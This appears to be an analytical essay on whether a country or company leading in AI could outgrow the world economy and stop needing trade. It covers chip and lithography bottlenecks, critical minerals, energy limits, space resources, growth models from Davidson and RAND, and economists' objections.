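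Memory is the immediate bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving too.

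Chinese AI companies are finding ways to use domestic chips. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But it plans to build a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre that reportedly contains only Chinese chips, according to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. Demand in China is so strong that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

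One of China's largest data centres is full of Chinese-designed chips, but it is small by American standards and depends on foreign factories. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI studied the site, which is Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips were running. They estimated the site's computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most of the chips at the Chinese site are Ascend 910Cs, many of which contain dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

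China is shorter of chips than of buildings to house them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. China therefore has nearly half as much capacity as the United States, although its main chip designer produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power.

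### What AI labour would speed up

A leader cut off from chip imports would have AI capable of doing most of the engineering, which China lacked when the controls began. This AI would help most with work that engineers do on a computer. Designing a chip, checking the design and writing the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine could all go much faster.

Automation would help less with finding a good manufacturing process, because that requires testing candidates on real wafers. The AI Futures Project expects that better simulations could replace some experiments, and that automated laboratories and researchers could run the others faster and learn more from each. But a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, however quickly an AI can analyse it afterwards.

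These delays matter most for *yield*, the share of dies that work. If defects fall randomly across a wafer:

*yield = e<sup>−(defects per mm² × area of die in mm²)</sup>*

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip with an area of 137 mm² and a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² AI chip would have a yield of only 12%. To raise that to 70%, the factory would have to cut defects almost sixfold. If it ran one batch at a time and learned enough from each to cut defects by 10%, it would need 17 batches, which would take more than four years. If AI analysis doubled the cut to 20%, it would need eight batches, which would take two years. Real factories overlap their batches and learn faster, but they still have to wait for a result before they can build on it.

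Construction and mirror-making are harder to speed up. Robots could work on a factory around the clock, and a leading economy could prepare several sites at once. It could also make many trial mirrors in parallel instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next, though each would still take months.

AI might instead find a way to avoid copying ASML, as American chemists did with rubber. The American company xLight is developing a particle accelerator that would supply EUV light to ASML's machines, and another, Substrate, is trying to build a lithography system that uses X-rays. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, electron beams can already draw very fine patterns, but they do it point by point, which is too slow for anything but prototypes and other small jobs. Huawei has chosen to stack layers of older transistors. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's AI chips to use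 this method until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack more advanced transistors.

### How long replacement would take

ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from its demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 to volume production of 5-nanometre chips at TSMC in 2020. Nobody has measured how much of that time went on thinking and how much on building, running and waiting, so any estimate for an automated leader has to assume a split. If AI does the mental work ten times as fast, and the whole process originally took 13 years:

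*replacement time = 13 years × (physical share ÷ physical speed-up + mental share ÷ 10)*

| Physical share of the 13 years | AI speeds up only mental work | Robots also double the speed of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 75% | 10.1 years | 5.2 years |

A reasonable range is therefore about four to ten years for a leader whose AI can do the engineering but not the building, and three to five years under full automation. Making AI think a hundred times as fast would barely change the higher figures, because nearly all the remaining time goes to physical processes.

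These estimates assume that the leader starts with a crude demonstration machine, develops missing materials such as photoresist alongside the machine, and neither steals ASML's documents nor hires its engineers, either of which could save years. The United States would have a head start on the light source, which ASML makes in San Diego, but would be far behind on mirrors. ASML lost time because its customers and investors doubted that EUV would ever be profitable, and a determined government could avoid that delay. However, repeated failure to copy a single part could push the total beyond ten years.

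In the meantime the leader could keep using the machines it already owned, but it would struggle to expand. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If rivals kept up that pace for three years while the leader's capacity stood still, the ratio of their capacity to the leader's would grow 36-fold.

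## Energy, minerals and land

A leading AI economy could eventually learn to make lithography machines, but it could never reproduce ore deposits, farmland or sunny deserts. These fixed natural resources are therefore the most likely reason a fully automated leader would still need other countries in the long run.

However, much of the apparent dependence on foreign geology is dependence on foreign processing. The importing country has the ore but lacks the plants and skills to turn it into metal, which more factories and better engineers can fix. The National Mining Association, an American industry group, counts 16 minerals for which the United States relied entirely on imports in 2025, and 54 for which imports met more than half of its needs. These totals do not separate minerals that the country has too little of in the ground at a usable concentration from those it has but lacks the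 capacity to process.

Rare earths, gallium and copper show how much the cases differ. *Reserves* are the deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The copper figures are for 2024 and the others for 2025.

| | Rare earths | Gallium | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American use met by net imports | 67% | 100% | About 45% |
| American reserves | 1.9 million tons | No official figure | About 47 million tons |
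| Time to add supply | About five years to restart refining at an old mine | A year or more at an existing alumina refinery | 29 years from discovery for an average new mine |
| Main substitute | Motors with weaker magnets or none | Silicon, in some chips | Aluminium, in wiring |

### Rare earths

The rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tons in 2025 and has about half of known reserves, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). China also refines over 90% of the world's supply.

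The American rare earth shortage is mostly in refining. The United States mined 51,000 tons, nearly twice the 27,000 tons of refined compounds and metals it used, but refined only 8,900 tons, up from 95 tons in 2022. The main American mine, Mountain Pass in California, reopened in 2018 and at first sent its ore to China for refining. It began separating rare earths again in 2023, but its owner kept selling ore to China until April 2025.

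Geology matters more for the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Mountain Pass has very little of them, and most of the world's supply comes from clays in southern China and Burma. Buying from allies may not remove the dependence. According to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), the heavy rare earths that the United States imports from countries such as Germany and Japan come from raw materials produced elsewhere. However, the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025.

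In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The following month, a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week. In October, China added five more elements and extended its controls to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October rules a month later, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The April licensing requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), although Johnston reports that China has given some exporters general licences.

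Rare earths have substitutes for many uses, but these are usually less effective. Some electric cars already have motors without rare earths, but these motors tend to be heavier, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a car.

### Gallium

Gallium goes into radar, lasers and some fast chips. China produced 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium in 2025, and the United States has produced none since 1987, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). But gallium is not scarce. Refiners get it as a by-product of bauxite, an aluminium ore that contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton. American firms use 19 tons of gallium a year, the amount in 380,000 tons of bauxite. A large alumina refinery processes several million tons of bauxite a year. American bauxite is poor, but some American zinc ores also contain about 50 grams of gallium per ton, and nobody recovers it.

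China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. American imports of the metal then more than doubled, to an estimated 25 tons in 2025, while the average price rose by about 30%, to $580 per kilogram. Much of this metal probably came from China through other countries. In November 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. It has since extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, but still bans sales to military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

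New gallium supply could come quickly. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes a project at an alumina refinery in Wagerup, Western Australia. Its backers announced a capacity of 100 tons a year, about five times American use, and initially aimed to start production in 2026, roughly a year after the announcement. The United States could also stockpile ten years' worth of gallium at current use, which would cost about $110 million and take a fifth of a year's world output. A stockpile would be most valuable for the many military chips in which nothing can replace gallium.

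### Copper

An economy needs copper in much larger quantities, so stockpiling is expensive. The United States has plenty of ore but few smelters, and it exports some ore while importing refined metal. USGS's *Copper* (2026) reports that lower ore grades and equipment shutdowns affected several American mines in 2025.

The data company S&P Global estimated in 2024 that an American mine takes 29 years on average to go from discovery to production. Geologists found the Resolution deposit in Arizona in 1995, and it had not produced any copper three decades later. Robots could dig and build faster, but much of the delay comes from exploration, permits, financing and lawsuits. A government that badly wanted copper could shorten most of these delays.

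Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. An aluminium wire needs a cross-sectional area about 60% larger than a copper wire's to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so a leading economy with enough energy could extract it from ordinary clay if it could not import bauxite.

Cheap energy and labour would also make poorer copper ores worth mining. Miners have to process 200 tons of ore for each ton of copper at a grade of 0.5%, and 1,000 tons at 0.1%. Below about 0.1%, extraction becomes much harder. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in *A Second Iron Age Ahead?* (1976) that most of the copper in ordinary rock is locked inside the crystals of other minerals, so extracting it takes far more energy than crushing and sorting.

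### Fast growth and finite deposits

At the 2025 rate of mining, American rare-earth reserves would last 37 years and China's 163. If mining doubled every year, the American reserves would last just over five years and China's, which are 23 times as large, just over seven. Even if American companies could use the whole world's reserves, they could sustain that growth for only about five more years.

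Recycling would help very little during such growth, because the products available to recycle date from when the economy was smaller. If all products last equally long and recyclers recover everything:

*largest share of demand that recycling can meet = 2<sup>−(product lifetime ÷ doubling time of demand)</sup>*

For products that last ten years, recycling could meet half of demand if demand doubled every ten years, but only 0.1% if it doubled every year.

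A very fast-growing leader would therefore have to turn to poorer ores and more common elements whether or not it traded. Trade would delay this, and the delay would help most at the start, when the leader was still building refineries. Reserves also exclude deposits that are not yet worth mining. Johnston puts American rare-earth resources, which include those deposits, at 3.6 million tons, nearly twice the reserves.

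### Electricity for a larger economy

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is only about 3% of the world's electricity, but much of the demand is in a few places. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites alone have a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand.

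Neither the United States nor China would have to import much fuel to power its data centres. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. Both countries produce most of these fuels at home. But China imports a large share of its oil and gas, and was more exposed than the United States when war disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

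The immediate shortage is of equipment and grid connections. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* found that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Some American developers are generating power on site instead of using the grid, but they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses to make the supply reliable. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect soon.

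Doubling American electricity generation would take another 4,400 TWh a year. That is about seven years of the whole world's growth in solar output, which is just over 600 TWh a year according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. China is much better placed to expand quickly. It makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installed more than 300 gigawatts of them in 2025, several times as many as the United States. If the United States led in AI, it would first have to build panel factories, which is again a problem of processing rather than geology.

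### How much sunlight falls on home territory

The amount of sunlight a country receives limits how much solar power it can generate. The next table estimates this limit, assuming that solar panels cover all of a country's land and convert 20% of the light they receive.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | 9.1 million km² | 9.4 million km² |
| Average sunlight, including nights and winters | 180 watts per m² | 170 watts per m² |
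| Total sunlight | 1,640 terawatts | 1,600 terawatts |
| Electricity at 20% efficiency | 2.9 million TWh a year | 2.8 million TWh a year |
| Multiple of the country's current generation | About 650 | About 270 |

Solar panels on a tenth of American land, an area equal to about a third of the country's grazing land, would generate 65 times as much electricity as the United States does now and ten times as much as the world uses. At the usual 3 tons of copper per megawatt, they would require about 550 million tons, more than ten times American reserves, so aluminium would have to replace most of the copper.

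To outgrow the world, the United States economy would have to grow almost 300-fold. At its current electricity use per dollar of output, it would then need solar panels on nearly half of its land. Replacing oil and gas with electricity would increase that area, while greater efficiency would reduce it. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Heavy industry has less room to improve. Aluminium smelters, for example, use about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and the chemical minimum is about 6.

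Nuclear power takes up much less land than solar, but it adds heat to the planet. Nuclear plants that generated 2.9 million TWh a year would release about 1,000 terawatts of heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is 2 watts per square metre, or about half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A leader could therefore generate more than the solar ceiling, but probably not many times more without changing the climate for everyone.

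These limits leave room for an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, so a shortage of energy at home would not force the United States or China to keep trading. But the limits would make it hard for either country to stay far ahead, because each has only about 6% of the world's land. If other countries eventually used their own land as productively, the leader's share of output would fall towards its share of the world's sunlight.

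### Taking resources in space

The Forethought essay's second argument for how a country could outgrow the world offers a way around this limit. Davidson suggests that a leader could take resources nobody owns, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output a billionfold if raw materials did not run out first. There might be enough material, since surrounding the Sun with solar collectors at Mercury's distance would take about an eighth of that planet's mass if the collectors weighed a kilogram per square metre.

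Davidson thinks taking most of the solar system's energy would mainly make an existing lead permanent. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output because it has better technology. Technology cannot improve forever, so American growth eventually stops and other countries catch up. But if the United States has already taken 90% of the solar system's energy, the other countries together will have only a ninth as much, even after they match its technology.

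Taking new resources would not create such a lead if each country took them in proportion to its output. A country with 60% of world output would take 60% of the energy and still have 60% of output afterwards. Davidson also expects other countries to resist if they can see that letting the leader take everything would leave them at its mercy. But the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, and the first country to reach the resources might have a decisive advantage. He leaves open whether one country would take everything.

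The answer depends partly on how many times the leader's equipment can copy itself before anyone else starts. If two countries begin together with equipment in proportion to their economies, a leader with 60% of their combined economy ends up with 60% of the energy. If they instead send equal amounts of equipment that doubles every year, but the leader starts seven years earlier, the leader will always have 128 times as much equipment as its rival and will end up with over 99% of the energy. If the rival sent ten times as much equipment to make up for its late start, the leader would still get about 93%.

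A head start in space is valuable only if rivals respect it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it has no rule for dividing up sunlight. Expanding from an Earth-sized energy supply to one a billion times as large takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. During that time, a rival with 40% of world output could build its own rockets, demand a share, or attack equipment that the leader would struggle to defend.

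## The arithmetic of outgrowing the rest of the world

A country's share of world output rises only while its economy grows faster than the rest of the world's as a whole. How long it takes to reach a given share depends on the gap between the two growth rates and on whether that gap stays constant or widens.

### Constant growth rates

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the leader's output divided by everyone else's. A quarter of world output corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, half to odds of 1, and 99% to odds of 99. If both sides grow at steady, continuously compounded rates:

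*years needed = ln(final odds ÷ initial odds) ÷ difference in growth rates*

To go from 25% to 50% of world output, a leader must triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so this takes 11 years if the leader's annual growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's. Going from 25% to 99% means multiplying that ratio by 297, which takes 57 years at the same growth gap.

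| Leader's growth advantage | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 10 points | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 points | 4 | 11 | 19 |

No large economy has kept a 10-point growth advantage for close to 57 years. If every economy grows at the same rate, shares of world output don't change, however high that rate is.

A head start can still raise the leader's share of world output. Suppose that automated economies double every year, and the leader automates three years before anyone else. If other economies barely grow during those three years, the leader's output grows about eightfold relative to theirs, and its share rises from 25% to 73%. Its share stops rising once the others automate, because all economies then double at the same rate. To reach 99% this way, the leader would need a head start of just over eight years.

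### Growth that speeds up

In the Forethought essay, Davidson describes a way for a lead to widen without any further advantage in technology or policy. He assumes that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives:

*Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − k × Y<sub>0</sub> × t)*

Here Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, t is time, and k measures how strongly size raises growth. Each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and output becomes infinite after 20 years. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, and the leader's final share depends on how long it holds.

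Full automation could produce growth like this because it lets an economy turn output into workers. Today a country can build machines quickly but cannot quickly raise more people to run them, so each extra machine adds less. Once AI and robots do the work, doubling the machines and robots doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically affect growth.

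That effect by itself gives fast growth at a steady rate. For growth to keep speeding up, productivity must also rise as the economy gets larger, for example because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Suppose that each doubling of machines and AI workers raises productivity by 10%. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes 9.1 and the one after that 8.3. The doubling times shrink much more slowly than in Davidson's formula, but an infinite number of doublings would still fit into 110 years.

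*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in income per person at the technological frontier has been roughly constant for 150 years. AI workers could restore the loop, since an economy can make more of them whenever it has more to invest.

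Economists dispute the historical pattern. Hanson describes growth as a series of steady rates with jumps between them. If AI causes one more jump, the leader's share of world output will change only because of its head start. Others fit a smooth curve in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power B. B is 1 in Davidson's formula and 0 when growth is steady. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE and pointed out that growth accelerates at any value above 0.

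### Why half of world output is the threshold

If larger economies grow faster, the largest one eventually outgrows the others. Davidson argues that countries that trade with each other count as a single economy for this purpose, so a leader with 25% of world output would face a rival with 75%. By the time k × t reaches 1.3, the leader's output has grown from 0.25 to 0.37 times the starting world total, while everyone else's has grown from 0.75 to 30 times that total, which reduces the leader's share to about 1%.

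The result reverses if the other countries do not trade. The same leader, facing five isolated countries that each start with 15% of world output, would have 93% of it by the time k × t reached 3.96.

A leader that starts with more than half of world output outgrows the rest of the world even if the other economies unite. The next table shows a leader that starts with 55% and grows by 3% in the first year.

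| Year | Leader's growth rate | Growth rate of everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2.5% | 55% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 30 | 30% | 9% | 76% |
| 32 | 75% | 11% | 87% |
| 33 | 300% | 13% | 96% |

In year 33, k × t is 1.8. The leader gains only six percentage points of share in the first 20 years and 20 points in the last three years, so rivals watching only the shares would get little warning.

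Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by measuring a lead in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3%, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one. But the two-year doublings would have to continue for all 14 years, and a lead of only six months would produce a much smaller gap.

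The leader also needs enough energy for all this growth. In the table's scenario, its output would grow about 440-fold by the time it reached 99%. With B at 0.55 instead of 1, reaching 99% would take about 60 years and roughly 4,200-fold growth, because everyone else would grow much more in the meantime. Solar panels on all American land could not power that much growth at today's efficiency, so if acceleration is that gentle, an American leader would have to use energy far more efficiently or get it from space before it could outgrow the world.

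The 50% threshold is exact only if trade makes several countries grow like one economy. Real trading partners have different laws and languages and keep some technology from each other. The rest of the world might therefore grow like a smaller economy, and a leader with 45% of world output might still outgrow the other 55%. Davidson's model also leaves out the immediate cost of leaving world trade and the chance that other countries copy the leader's technology.

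### Getting past half

Davidson doubts that the United States could use trade to go from a quarter of world output to a majority, because it would fall behind a united rest of the world if it refused to trade, and so could not credibly demand most of the gains. He suggests that a lead in AI could take it past half instead, citing Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to the footnotes to the Forethought essay. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. China, which Davidson credits with about a fifth of world output, would reach two thirds by the same calculation.

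Britain is a precedent for the size of the gain but not for its speed. Its gain took four centuries, which amounts to a growth advantage of about half a percentage point a year. The United States would need an advantage of 21 points a year to gain eightfold in ten years.

Britain also gained partly by adding people. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates imply that its share of world population roughly tripled over the same period. A leader could add AI workers much faster than Britain added people, but only as fast as it could get chips and robots for them.

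Davidson's other route is an alliance, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. This is true at market exchange rates, at which the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan together produce somewhat under 60%. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries reduces their share to about 40%. Market rates better indicate who can buy chips and machine tools on the world market, but price-adjusted figures are closer to how much each side can build and manufacture. On the price-adjusted figures, the alliance would need a gain from AI to pass the threshold. The United States alone would start at about 15% and reach 59% if its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's.

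An alliance might also split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold an alliance together, and that a single country faces less risk of this because its government can stop a region from breaking away. The risk seems more serious for America's allies than he suggests, because the United States could later outgrow them too if AI raised its share of the alliance's output to well over half.

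### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world, though he finds the idea "strikingly plausible". In his scenario, a company automates AI research first and uses its lead to buy most of the world's computing power. For some months it controls nearly all useful cognitive labour. It then has to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before a rival catches up with its AI.

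He puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. If the company starts with $1 trillion of capital that doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time of the company's capital | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
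| Three months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| One year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers is about a year. The company would then need to stay ahead for more than eight years, and longer if other people's capital grew too.

He later decided that the race should start once AI software had stopped improving rapidly, when the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. In the comments on the essay, he described what might be the most plausible version, with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first, though he still bets against the company. Doubling every month for all six months would produce only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average, so his version works only if the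 doublings speed up a great deal.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is more confident. He argued that if AI made progress 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead today, and the company could sell software and other products to pay for materials and labour until its robots could sustain themselves. Davidson answered that the company would go faster with help from existing manufacturers, which might demand a large share of the proceeds.

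Both figures probably overstate how much the company has to build. Much of the world's capital is in roads, offices and other things that do not make more capital, and Davidson accepts that other countries would not devote all of their capital to growth. Raising the first trillion would still be hard. Anthropic has committed nearly that much, but over several years and mostly for computing power, which cannot build factories.

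### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the conditions under which an early lead in AI keeps growing. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to close as the follower catches up, but the gaps also widen one another. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, better AI is worth using more widely, and higher income pays for more hardware.

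If hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow even when each gap would close by itself. This happens if:

*effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the use gap closes*

Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If both effects are 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, investment can create a similar loop, in which the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can. A lead also grows if better AI speeds up AI research enough for the quality gap to widen by itself.

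Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, for head starts of 3 to 24 months. The table gives results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Response of investment | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |
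| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening but had not reached 100-fold. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

Self-reinforcing AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The median time to reach that gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. When the follower responded to a fivefold gap with strong measures against the leader's research and hardware, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

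These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The setting for self-reinforcement ran from −0.30, where the quality gap closes quickly, to 0.50, where it widens quickly, and every value in between was equally likely. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing AI by assumption. Of those, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest (82 runs). Someone who thought self-reinforcing AI had a one-in-ten chance, and accepted all the other ranges, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13% instead of 51%.

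The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma derived it from estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software, then assumed that a quarter of the leader's advantage would remain after others copied it. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

The model measures income per person, so a 100-fold gap also doesn't mean 99% of world output. With 4% of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income per person, the United States would produce 81% of world output. The follower gains no advantage in the model from having more people or a larger economy. The model therefore has no equivalent of Davidson's 50% threshold, and a very small country could pull away from the rest of the world.

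The model's most important simplification for the question of trade dependence is that both economies make the same single good, so neither can lack a lithography machine or a magnet that only the other produces. Sytsma acknowledges that the model has no explicit trade in goods or services and represents the spread of technology only as a rate at which gaps close. If the leader sold AI products to the follower, for example, both might gain, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own. Because the model treats both economies as self-sufficient, it can show how a lead might compound between them but not whether the leader could become self-sufficient.

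### Doubts about ever-faster growth

Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate nearly this much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of about 2%. Even if AI outperformed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only around 4%. If a leader grew at 4% and everyone else at 2%, the leader would take 285 years to go from a quarter of world output to 99%.

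According to the survey team's summary, some of the economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has, and noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about an economy that can manufacture its own workers, because no such economy has existed. Construction delays do limit growth, but output could still double every two years or so. The survey's fast scenario also stops short of full automation, so its forecasts do not directly contradict Davidson's.

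A stronger objection is that the tasks machines cannot yet do may limit growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

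In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only once machines take over the last few tasks. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links.

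The economist Matt Clancy explained in a 2023 debate why automation has not sped up growth. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest, but new ideas also become 1% harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. For growth to speed up, automation has to go much faster or reach every task. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as regulation, slow experiments and scarce materials, to prevent that. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade.

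His opponent, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, put the chance at 65%. Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks attract investment, and that growth held back by a few tasks would surge once machines could do them (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*).

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) supports Besiroglu on the importance of speed, finding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Much of the paper's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. The need for human workers can delay explosive growth only until full automation arrives, but shortages of land, time or imported machines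 could still prevent it after that.

Even then, growth might not keep accelerating, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the number of AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as needing both more capable systems and more efficient ones. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. If doubling cumulative research effort less than doubles either capability or efficiency, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round requires, and growth slows.

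Output statistics could also understate a leader's growth. When one industry becomes far more productive, its prices fall and people spend more of their income on everything else, so measured output rises slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that factories, buildings and infrastructure could still expand enormously. A leader might then own nearly all the world's robots while its share of world output, measured in money, was well below 99%.

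## Trade as a channel for losing a technological lead

A leader that grows faster than others because it has better technology will stop pulling ahead once they have the same technology. In the Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent *technological diffusion*, the spread of its technology to others by sale, copying, leaks, theft or movement of people. Much of this diffusion happens through trade.

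| Channel | How foreigners learn | Likely effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Products | They buy a machine and take it apart | AI speeds up the analysis, if the buyer has good AI |
| AI outputs | They train their own model on a better model's answers | Matters more, because AI does more of the work |
| Suppliers and joint ventures | They receive drawings, specifications and training | The leader's AI could run a foreign factory without explaining its methods |
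| People | They hire engineers who know the technology | Few human engineers are left to hire |
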